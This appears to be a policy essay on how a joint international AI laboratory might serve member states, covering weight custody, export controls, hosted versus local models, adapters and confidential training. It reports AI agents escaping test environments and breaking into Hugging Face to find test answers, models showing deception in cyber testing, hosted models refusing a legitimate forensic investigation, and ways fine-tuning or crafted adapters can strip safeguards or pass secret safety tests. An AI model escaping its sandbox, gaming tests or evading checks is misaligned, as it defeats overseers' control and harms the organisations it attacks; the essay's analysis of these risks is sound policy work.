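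The company that runs the data centre can also expose the service to foreign law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, building national data centres to escape American cloud platforms mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. If an American company ran the neutral country's data centre, the US government could affect the service by giving the company orders. Staff can also be subject to the laws of their home countries. CERN's protocol gives officials immunity for their official work, but only in the states that are party to it, so an engineer from any other country could face prosecution at home.

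The hardest problem is the export law of the country where the technology originated. In January 2025 a US rule placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal authority behind the rule survived, and in June 2026 the US government used that authority to restrict access to running models. The 2025 rule would also have given eighteen close allies preferential treatment and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, and Luxembourg, which hosts the data embassy, were not among the eighteen, so they would have had trouble importing enough computing power to fill a large data centre.

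If an American company develops the model, as it probably would in Forethought's plan, the US government could refuse to let the weights leave for a neutral country. A model that other countries trained themselves would have weaker ties to American law, though it would still run on American chips. The host's promises do not bind the supplying state, but that state can join a protocol like CERN's and agree that its export orders may not interfere with the laboratory's property or service. This would achieve little if the state kept an open-ended exception for national security, which the United States would be very reluctant to give up. A narrower exception might be negotiable, such as one that lets a government suspend exports for a few weeks while arbitrators review its reasons.

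None of the plans for joint laboratories described above names a neutral custodian for the weights. Abecassis and colleagues instead advise the partnership to minimise its use of computing power that is in non-member states or foreign-owned. They say better hardware security could change this assessment by making it harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal comes closer to the idea of a neutral custodian. He suggested that governments hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store and guard it. An agency can detect missing uranium by weighing its stock, but a similar check would not reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

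A neutral or allied host seems better suited to keeping a reserve copy than to running the main service. The members could store the encrypted weights in a data embassy, which needs few chips and little power, and keep the parts of the key in their own countries. If the leading member took over the data centres, six of the nine founders could still decrypt the reserve and start the model elsewhere, provided they had enough processors to run it. The host could not read the weights, so it would have little to gain by seizing them.

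## Members' demand for control over the AI they depend on

Dividing the key and the data centres among several states protects the members as a group, but each member still depends on a model it does not control. Governments usually discuss this as a matter of sovereignty, but that word is too broad to be much use in a treaty. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, separates three ambitions it covers: controlling data centres, training leading models at home, and setting national rules for AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) criticises companies for selling "sovereignty-as-a-service", from "sovereign" clouds to "sovereign" language models. A sealed copy in a national data centre could be labelled "sovereign" and still stop working when its licence expired.

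### Five demands that a member can check

A member can learn more by asking for specific things. The table lists five such demands and shows how far each way of providing the model meets them.

| Demand | Plain API | Sealed local copy | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else reads the state's requests | No | Yes, if the member can check the software | Yes |
| The model does not refuse lawful state tasks | Only if the laboratory grants an exception | Only if the laboratory supplies a suitable version | Yes, once the member has altered the model |
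| Nobody changes or retires a version without consent | Only by promise | Yes, if the copy runs without renewal | Yes |
| The service survives war or a cut cable | No, if the cable or the laboratory's data centre fails | Until the licence expires, or longer if the copy runs without renewal | Yes, as long as the state's own machines survive |
| The state has a say in how the model is built | Only through its vote | Only through its vote | Only through its vote, though it can retrain its copy |

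Confidentiality depends on who owns the servers as well as where they are. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, the US Cloud Act can reach data stored outside the United States on American-owned servers. Confidential computing would leave the owner with only encrypted requests to hand over. Providers may also share data without being ordered to. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that South Korea's data protection authority temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from app stores in 2025 after finding that the company had sent user data to firms in China and the United States without consent.

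A member state wants to keep using the version of a model that it has tested. A tax office that has spent months checking a model's answers against national law has to repeat much of that work when the model changes. But the laboratory has good reasons to make changes, such as repairing a dangerous flaw, and a member that insists on an old version doesn't get those repairs.

War can interrupt a service in a country that is not fighting. In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Stauffacher writes that the resulting outages spread through banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A local copy protects a state from such outages but not from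 an attack on its own data centre, so a state that fears both needs a copy at home and a service abroad. Estonia keeps a backup in Luxembourg because of the second danger.

Four of the five demands concern the use of a finished model, and a sealed copy that runs without renewal can meet three of those four. Only transferring the weights lets the state decide for itself what the model refuses to do.

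### When hosted models refused the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data online, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated.

Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened. They first sent the material to leading models behind commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused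 "a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials mentioned in it left the company.

The hosted models may well have been capable of the work, but their providers had no way to check who was asking. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes that a provider could grant a narrow exception if it could verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of verification, so it stands to gain from the proposal. But OpenAI took a similar step after the attack, bringing Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users wider access to its models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue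 OpenAI agent*.

A joint laboratory should find this easier than a company with millions of customers, because it serves few governments and each could register its cyber defence team before an incident. But the laboratory could not promise to carry out every lawful state task, because a member's own law may allow its intelligence service to break into a partner's network. The treaty would have to list the protected tasks, and analysing an attack on the member's own systems is an obvious one to include.

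An exception would not help a member that suspects the laboratory. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it began its analysis, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role only on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI's models, it would have given the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in. A member would have the same problem with a hosted model if it were investigating an attack by the laboratory's agents or by another member.

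Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This advice gives a member state a reason to keep a second model in reserve, but a much weaker reason to demand the weights of the joint laboratory's best model, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face.

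### The choice between dependency and weakness

Abecassis and colleagues make the most developed argument that states need more control than a foreign supplier will give them. The argument has the following steps.

1. Leading AI will bring large economic and military advantages.
2. A mid-sized state cannot build it alone. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%.
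3. A state that cannot build leading AI must either use foreign systems or limit its use of AI.
4. If it uses foreign systems, the states that control them can copy its data, restrict the service, withhold the best capabilities, build their own values into the models and demand worse terms of trade. This is dependency.
5. If it limits its use, it falls behind states that do not. This is weakness.
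6. Several mid-sized states can build competitive models together by pooling their computing power, researchers and data.
7. A jointly governed partnership guarantees its members access to those models.

The first five steps imply that a mid-sized state on its own must choose between dependency and weakness. The last two are supposed to provide a way to avoid that choice.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks that nobody disputes the logic, but that critics, himself included, dispute the premises. States slightly behind the frontier might do well enough, the United States might prove a reliable supplier, or today's methods might stop working. He nevertheless sees growing evidence for the worst case. The fourth step became harder to dismiss in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two models, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts. Abecassis and colleagues add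 that the dependency is worse for governments than for firms, because a firm can change supplier, while citizens have no alternative to government services such as the tax office.

The third step is the weakest, because a state can depend a little on several suppliers. Chatham House, a research institute in London, calls this hedging and gives the example of Japan, which uses American chips and cloud services, works with domestic telecommunications firms and invests in Japanese-language models for its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model hosted at home. For security-critical work, they want governments to test switching to that model regularly. They also point out that in June 2026 the US directed its own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers. Chatham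 House warns, however, that hedging takes considerable expertise and may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious.

Abecassis and colleagues reject open-weight models as a solution, partly because licences can restrict their use. Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications, but GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which Straight Arrow describes as allowing unrestricted commercial use without caps or registration. The objection therefore applies only to some models. Abecassis and colleagues also give differing figures for the gap in quality. In a table they put open models more than six months behind closed ones, but elsewhere they write that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities, with a lag of only three months.

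Their better objection is that the supply of open models could end. Straight Arrow reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, while the Trump administration has debated barring American companies from using Chinese ones. A state would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated. So relying on other countries' open models may still be a form of dependence, as Chatham House also notes.

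### Depending on partners

Whether joint governance ends dependency turns on the seventh step, the guarantee of access. Suppose a joint laboratory succeeds in building a leading model, and a member uses it through a plain API. The harms that Abecassis and colleagues expect from a foreign supplier then look like this:

- The laboratory can still copy the member's data, because its servers can read the requests.
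- It can still restrict or degrade the service.
- It would find it harder to withhold its best capabilities, since members help to run it and can find out what it has built.
- The member can vote on the values and priorities that go into training.
- The treaty can fix the price and other terms for years ahead.

The member therefore gains some protection, mostly against the last three harms. It now depends on its partners instead of a foreign supplier, and it is still exposed to the first two harms, the ones that could stop a ministry's work or reveal its secrets.

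A small country is probably less likely to be cut off by a joint laboratory it belongs to than by a company, because the laboratory may lose money, researchers or a data centre as well as a user. Chatham House thinks that collective action lowers the risk that others can isolate or coerce a single state, but it cautions that shared sovereignty "does not automatically deliver autonomy". It expects such arrangements to work best when states face common threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline. If that trust failed, a member that contributes 2% of the budget would have little to bargain with.

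The partnership would also depend on suppliers, above all the American companies that sell the chips, so a joint laboratory can reduce its members' dependence on foreign models and still leave them largely dependent on foreign chips.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website that presents the same proposal, makes a stronger version of the supporters' claim. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training and then run the model themselves, with "independent inference capacity" in each country. A member that did this would escape most of the dependency, because its partners could neither read its requests nor stop its service.

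A member can run the model independently only if it has the weights or a sealed copy that needs no renewal, and in either case it could keep using that model after leaving. The claim that joint governance avoids the choice between dependency and weakness is therefore most convincing under the arrangements that weaken the exit clause. With hosted access, a state has to trust its partners for as long as it wants to use the model.

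### A say in how the model is built

Even a perfectly reliable service would not meet the fifth demand. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to a model does nothing about the risks of the technology itself. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Anthropic's models got out of badly configured tests and broke into outside organisations' systems. They also cite Claude Mythos 5, which Europe had wanted to use to find flaws in its own software. The UK's AI Security Institute described the model's behaviour in cyber testing as the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

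According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, making a model safe requires decisions during training and testing, such as rewarding honesty and taking care not to reinforce bad behaviour. A customer has no part in these decisions, and neither does a state that downloads the finished weights, though it can try to correct the model afterwards. Members of a joint laboratory would share in them whether they used the model through an API or ran it domestically, so hosted access is no disadvantage in this respect.

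How large a part depends on the voting rules. Suppose nine members with equal votes need six to approve a training plan, and each of the other eight is equally likely to vote for or against it. One member's vote decides the matter only if exactly five of the others are in favour. The chance of this is

C(8,5) / 2⁸ = 56 / 256 ≈ 22%,

where C(8,5) is the number of ways to choose five members out of eight. With 20 members and a threshold of 14, the chance is only about 5%. Under Forethought's plan, in which the United States has 52% of the votes, it is zero for every other member whenever a simple majority is enough. Governments do not vote at random, and a member can also exert influence by persuading others or by sending good researchers. Still, a small state should not confuse having a vote with having control.

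Its influence would also be limited to the joint laboratory's own models. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face whether or not Europe had such a laboratory. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey claim only that a partnership's members could choose priorities other than winning a commercial race, not that the partnership would automatically favour safety. To influence other developers, governments would need rules that apply to them. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU have jointly called for measures to control frontier models, but this is so far only a call to action.

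### Apertus and the case for open public models

Switzerland has taken a different route to control by publishing Apertus, a model that its public sector built. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They publish its weights, training data and code, so users can see what went into it, run it and change it. In its July announcement of version 1.5, CSCS (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders, Imanol Schlag, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

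The canton of Ticino is a small administration that runs its own AI translator. Its officials translate confidential documents between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. They are allowed to use online translators but must follow data protection rules, and sometimes remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton installed processors in its own data centre to run the smaller version of Apertus, which has 8 billion weights. As a result, nobody else can read the documents, change the model or switch it off. A local company, Artificialy, adapted the model for the canton. In Artificialy's tests, the adapted model scored 94% on translation, against 92% for the unadapted version of Apertus with 70 billion weights. The canton planned to begin with about 100 employees.

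Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models like Apertus as public infrastructure. He argues that adapting these models to national languages, laws, farming and health care would deliver most of the development benefit at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Singapore has already adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages.

However, Apertus is a poor substitute for a leading model. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes an Artificialy engineer's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. In the Apertus team's own tests, its largest model did much worse than open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions and, as of September 2026, had not used it for clients. Openness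 causes some of the gap, because the developers avoid data they could not lawfully publish. A state could use Apertus for translation and still want the joint laboratory's model for cyber defence.

### Why withholding the weights may still be right

Cyber defence teams need capabilities similar to those attackers need. OpenMined, which favours neither fully open nor fully closed models, says that providers of hosted models watch for abuse, quickly repair dangerous capabilities and are legally identifiable when something goes wrong. Hosting also makes public oversight easier. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order corrective measures from providers of both hosted and open-weight models, but providers of open weights cannot apply them to copies already downloaded.

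The security case for withholding weights is strongest when the joint laboratory's model is clearly better than anything available for download. Otherwise, withholding them mainly inconveniences the laboratory's own members. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". A laboratory could give members the weights of older models once equally capable ones are public, and host only the models that are still ahead. Members would then fully control a model for their routine services, though not the most capable one.

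Control over weights is also worth little to a state that cannot run them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, and at one byte per weight it would fill about half the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. Many governments could afford that server, but running it day and night is harder. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four engineers working about 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Stauffacher observes that most developing countries are short of energy, computing power, data, skilled people and capital all at once, and that donated hardware achieves nothing without electricity, connections and engineers.

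A state that received the joint laboratory's weights but had to rent foreign servers to run them would still depend on a foreign company, and the laboratory would have one more data centre to worry about. For such a state, a reliable hosted service may provide more practical control than a file of weights. The state could also use an open model hosted by someone else, and if it fell out with that host, it could move to another that runs the same weights. CSCS already offers the open model Apertus to Swiss academics through an API.

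## Adapting a hosted model to a member's own needs

Ticino could have its translator adapted because it is built on Apertus, which anyone can download and retrain. Members of a joint laboratory would want similar work done on a hosted model without holding its weights. A country with a small national language would want the model to write that language as well as it writes English. A benefits office would want the model to sort claims into the categories of national law and draft decisions in the form the country's courts accept. An intelligence service would want help with reports that nobody outside the service may read. Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting fine-tuning might do the most harm to people who use languages with little text to train on.

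Some adaptations need no training. Others need fine-tuning that the laboratory can do for the member, and a few are possible only for someone who has the weights.

### What instructions and documents can do

The simplest adaptation is a standing instruction that the ministry's software adds to every request, such as a style guide or a list of permitted categories. For longer material, the usual method is retrieval, in which the software searches the ministry's documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for organisations that want answers about documents the vendor did not train on. Its weak point is the search, because the model will quote the passage it receives even if it is the wrong one.

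Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, compared ways of giving a model new facts. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news reports from June and July 2025, translated them into English and asked questions about them. The two models they used, with 8 and 14 billion weights, were older than the news and could rarely answer without help. These are the shares of correct answers in English:

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
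|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| Adapter | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Retrieval of one document | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Retrieval of ten, with the best three selected | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% |

Retrieval beat both ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, but it was slower. On the smaller model, the best retrieval system took about four seconds to begin an answer, while the fine-tuned versions took less than half a second. Most offices can wait four seconds. Fine-tuning also displaced what the model had learned before. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on successive batches of news, accuracy fell from about 27% to about 12%.

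Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They used four-option multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, so guessing would score 25%. Llama2-7B scored 28% unaided, 33% after further training on the raw text, 67% with retrieval and 83% after training on sample questions and answers. But the sample questions had the same format as the test and came from the same event descriptions, so the model learned how to take this test as well as what had happened. A ministry that asks the model to do one task thousands of times in the same form may see a similar gain, but one that wants answers to unpredictable questions probably will not.

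Retrieval also makes it easier to keep up with changes in national law. When parliament amends the tax code, the ministry can replace the document the same afternoon, whereas a fine-tuned model has to be retrained. Officials can also check the passage behind an answer. A member that leaves keeps its document collection and search software, and can connect them to another model.

Retrieval helps less with skills. A model that writes clumsy Romansh probably won't improve much when it receives a few pages of good Romansh with each request. Members can also combine retrieval with training. In *FedRAG* (2025), training a small model to use retrieved text raised its average score from 22.0 to 30.5. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the test had only two runs, and the untrained model scored 17 in one and 27 in the other.

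### How an adapter works

A model's layers consist largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. The model turns its input into a column of numbers and multiplies it by one matrix after another, with simpler steps in between. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) gives the formula:

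W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the correction has rank 16, then B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns.

W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers, all fixed

B and A together: 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, all trained

262,144 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.39%

The product BA is as large as W, so the two can be added. But A first reduces the 8,192 numbers of an input to 16, and B turns those 16 back into 8,192. The correction therefore depends on only 16 features of the input, however large W is. (In practice, a constant also scales BA to set the strength of the correction.)

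If the same proportion held throughout a model with one trillion weights, an adapter would contain 3.9 billion numbers and take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fully fine-tuned version would be a second model of a terabyte or more. A server can load the original model once and apply the member's adapter specified in each request, but each fully fine-tuned version needs its own processors. If twenty members wanted five fully fine-tuned versions each, the laboratory would need at least a hundred eight-processor servers to keep them all ready.

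However, adapters perform somewhat worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, including one across more than 100 tasks in which adapters scored an average of 1.96 points lower. In another, on Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 also did worse. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning when the model learned from sample requests and answers, but not when it continued its original training on large amounts of text. For the matrix W above, rank 256 would mean training 6.25% as many numbers as W contains.

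The results also depend on the kind of training and on where the adapter is attached. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that even small-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good answers. Adapters did worse when attached only to the parts of the model that relate words to one another. The two methods are not interchangeable even when an adapted model scores well on the trained task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so a member should test an adapted model on its other work too.

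*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb: use an adapter for a new style or format, and full fine-tuning for a deep change in knowledge. Applied to the members of a joint laboratory, the evidence suggests roughly this division:

| What the member wants | Method likely to be enough | What the laboratory has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the ministry's style | Standing instructions | Plain API |
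| Answers based on current law | Retrieval | Plain API |
| Claims sorted into national categories | Adapter | Hosted fine-tuning |
| Fluent writing in a small language | High-rank adapter, or full fine-tuning on a lot of text | Hosted training, perhaps of all the weights |
| A rebuilt model, or an adapted one that still works after exit | Work on the weights themselves | A copy of the weights |

As long as a state belongs to the laboratory, it needs a copy of the weights only for changes that the laboratory does not offer to make. One example is Xu and colleagues' RING, which duplicates part of each layer, trains the duplicate on the new documents and adds a switch that chooses between the original and the duplicate. On the larger model in English, RING beat every retrieval system they tested. An ordinary fine-tuning service does not let customers rebuild a model in this way, though the laboratory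 could do the engineering for a member that asked.

### From a member's data to a running adapter

Suppose a member's language office wants the hosted model to translate official letters into a minority language. On a service like the ones companies run, the office's adapter would go through the following steps.

1. The office collects several thousand letters with approved translations and removes personal details.

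2. It uploads the file to the laboratory, whose staff can read it unless the two sides have agreed on something else.

3. The laboratory checks the data and trains A and B on its own servers.

4. It tests the adapted model and stores the adapter next to the original.

5. The office receives a name for the adapted model, which its software puts in every request.

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes an interface of this kind. The customer names a model and supplies a dataset, and gets back the job's status and the name of the finished model. The customer can use the model by that name but doesn't receive a copy of it.

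By default, the laboratory can inspect the training data, the adapter and the records of the training run, while the member sees only the results. The treaty could change this by stating that the member owns all three and that the laboratory may open them only to check for misuse or repair a fault. It should also bar other members from using the adapter without permission. The adapter needs the same protection as the data it was trained on, because a model can repeat parts of its training data, and anyone who can use the adapter may be able to extract some of it.

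### Owning an adapter without being able to run it

An adapter stores corrections to the weights of one model. Suppose a weight in the original model is 5 and the adapter's correction is −2, so the adapted model uses 3. In another model, the weight in the same position might be −1. Adding the correction there gives −3, a value that training didn't produce. The same mismatch occurs across billions of weights, and if the second model has matrices of a different size, the adapter can't be applied.

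A state that leaves the laboratory could therefore own its adapter, hold the file in its own archive and still be unable to use it. This loss, on top of the gap in general capability calculated earlier, strengthens the incentive to stay, but it also gives a cautious government a reason not to adapt the model in the first place.

A simple example shows how quickly distrust can discourage investment. Suppose an adaptation costs €2 million, saves €1 million a year, and works for three years before the laboratory retires the original model. With certain access, the member gains €1 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance at the start of each year that access ends for good. The expected savings are

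0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 2.44 million euros,

and the expected gain drops to €0.44 million. With a 20% chance each year, the expected savings are about €1.95 million and the project loses money.

A fine-tuned model can also stop working when nobody has left or broken a rule, as OpenAI's customers have recently learned. In 2025 OpenAI called fine-tuning "the tailored option", according to the software company Tessl. In May 2026 it closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. OpenAI lists 14 October 2026 as the date of notice, three months earlier, although its stated minimum for generally available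 models is six months.

OpenAI recommends a newer model as the replacement, but customers may not be able to rebuild their adaptation on it. In April, a reply in the company's forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) noted that the public documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as available for fine-tuning. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asks whether the money and computing power spent on a fine-tuned model are now wasted.

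A joint laboratory could promise its members to keep each original model running for a fixed number of years after accepting the last adapter for it. OpenAI already says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Members of a joint laboratory should have continued access as a right, without having to negotiate a purchase.

Such a promise does not help a state that leaves. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider how to help those who lose access to a model. The most practical help here is a right to receive the settings of the state's training run, the test questions with their results, and its training data, including any version that the laboratory cleaned or reformatted. The state can then train a new adapter on an open-weight model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, training a rank-16 adapter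 for a model with 70 billion weights needs about 145 gigabytes of memory, which two Nvidia A100 processors can provide, while full fine-tuning needs more than 560 gigabytes.

The data and tests are probably more useful to a departing member than the settings. Adapters are more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so settings that worked on the laboratory's model are only a starting point for another one. The laboratory may object to releasing data that contain many of its model's answers, because the member could use them for distillation. The laboratory could withhold those answers and release everything the member wrote itself.

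The adapter file is worth taking too, since it is small and does not contain the original weights. If the laboratory later publishes its old model, perhaps because equally capable models are already public, the former member can use the adapter with it again.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. This applies to hosted models too, because the laboratory would run the training for the member. Solaiman and colleagues note more generally that easier and cheaper adaptation can also enable harmful behaviour.

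Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. A model learns in training which requests to refuse, and Xu and colleagues found that new training can displace earlier learning. They tested knowledge of news, not safeguards, but refusals are probably vulnerable too. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models trained with adapters retain more of what they knew before, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. Adapters may therefore cause less accidental damage, but they don't protect against a member that wants to remove the safeguards.

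A provider can search the training data for prohibited material, test the finished model before releasing it, and monitor requests once the model is in use. OpenAI's service has included an automatic test of whether a fine-tuned model still refuses what it should. Kembery and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how each style of access affects a model's dangerous capabilities and its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. A joint laboratory would therefore need to test each adapted model separately, since a good result for the original is weak evidence about a version trained on a member's data.

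Screening will also reject legitimate work. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an attack would probably reject a training set made of the same logs, and a police force that wants a model to recognise fraud or extortion has to supply examples of both. The list of protected tasks that members need for ordinary requests would also have to cover training data.

If screening fails, the laboratory can still switch off the adapter within minutes because it stores the adapter itself. The member can keep using the original model without interruption. Kembery and colleagues cite fine-tuning through an API as a way to support more uses while keeping access reversible.

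### Secret data and what providers have offered governments

Screening works best when the laboratory can read the training data, but a member cannot allow that for classified work. Until recently, governments mostly avoided the problem by not training on secrets. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes retrieval as a way for a model to use secret files without storing them. Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured works on such systems, says retrieval preserves access controls because analysts can retrieve only what their job permits. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, still sees a "Catch-22": too much data creates security risks, but too little makes the tools less effective.

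The United States has gone furthest in putting commercial models on secret networks:

- Anthropic was the first AI company to win approval for classified military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) traces this to a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud that hosted Claude.
- In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed leading companies to offer their models at every level of classification and with fewer restrictions on users, as Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* reports.
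- In July the defence contractor BigBear.ai announced a device that runs models locally, without any network connection, for work up to the top-secret level. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* adds that agencies will be able to use the company's platform with models they have bought elsewhere.
- In August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work through a version of ChatGPT that the government's cloud security programme had authorised, according to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

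These offers give governments secure places to run a model and some choice between models. Training a model on classified data goes a step further. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, based on March 2026 reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train a copy of a model on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. The Pentagon wants to test the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

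Training a model on secrets removes the separation between clearance levels that retrieval preserves. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warns in myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* that such a model could reveal secrets, such as an agent's name, to military users who lack the right clearance. To reduce this risk, a member could train a separate adapter for each clearance level, and the server would apply only the adapters that the user is cleared for.

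When a government deals with a company from its own country, cleared company staff can review its secret data. In a joint laboratory, a member may not trust a foreign reviewer with its secret data, and its partners may not trust a reviewer from the member's own country to report a dangerous project.

### Training inside a sealed environment

Confidential computing, which can protect a sealed copy of the model, can also protect a training run, so that a member can adapt the model to its secret data without the laboratory reading the data or the member getting the weights. The member encrypts its data, the laboratory encrypts the weights, and each releases its key only to a protected area that runs a training program both have approved. The program trains the adapter, tests the adapted model on the laboratory's safety questions, and sends the laboratory the scores. The adapter stays encrypted,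 and the server applies it inside protected memory when the member's officials use the model.

The slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for protected training seems acceptable. Memory is a tighter limit. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes more than twice the memory of a server with eight B200 processors, and protected mode is inefficient across several servers. Protected training is therefore much easier with adapters than with full fine-tuning.

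The laboratory gives up the chance to look at the data, so it has to judge the adapted model by its answers. A test can only find problems that somebody thought to ask about. The questions have to stay secret from the member, because a state that knew them could train its adapter to pass. For the same reason, the laboratory should return only a pass or a fail, and limit the number of attempts.

Even so, a capable intelligence service could probably prepare an adapter that passes the tests and still helps it attack a partner's networks. The laboratory can reduce this risk by offering sealed training only on an older model that is no more capable than the open-weight models anyone can download. The member could gain little from this that it could not get by fine-tuning one of those models at home. For its newest model, the laboratory could instead offer retrieval in protected memory, which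 lets an intelligence service use its own files without changing the weights or the safeguards.

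## Cutting off a member that has not left, and rules against it

A member state in good standing can lose a hosted model and the adaptations it has built on that model. Such a cutoff is discriminatory if the member has neither left nor broken the rules, or if the cutoff treats it worse than other members in the same position.

No joint laboratory exists yet, so none has cut off a member. The closest evidence is from June 2026, when a company's customers lost access to two models overnight.

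### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It kept the model from the public because attackers could use the same skill. On 2 June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO confirmed that it would join, as CPO Magazine reported. Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but they had not yet agreed on terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

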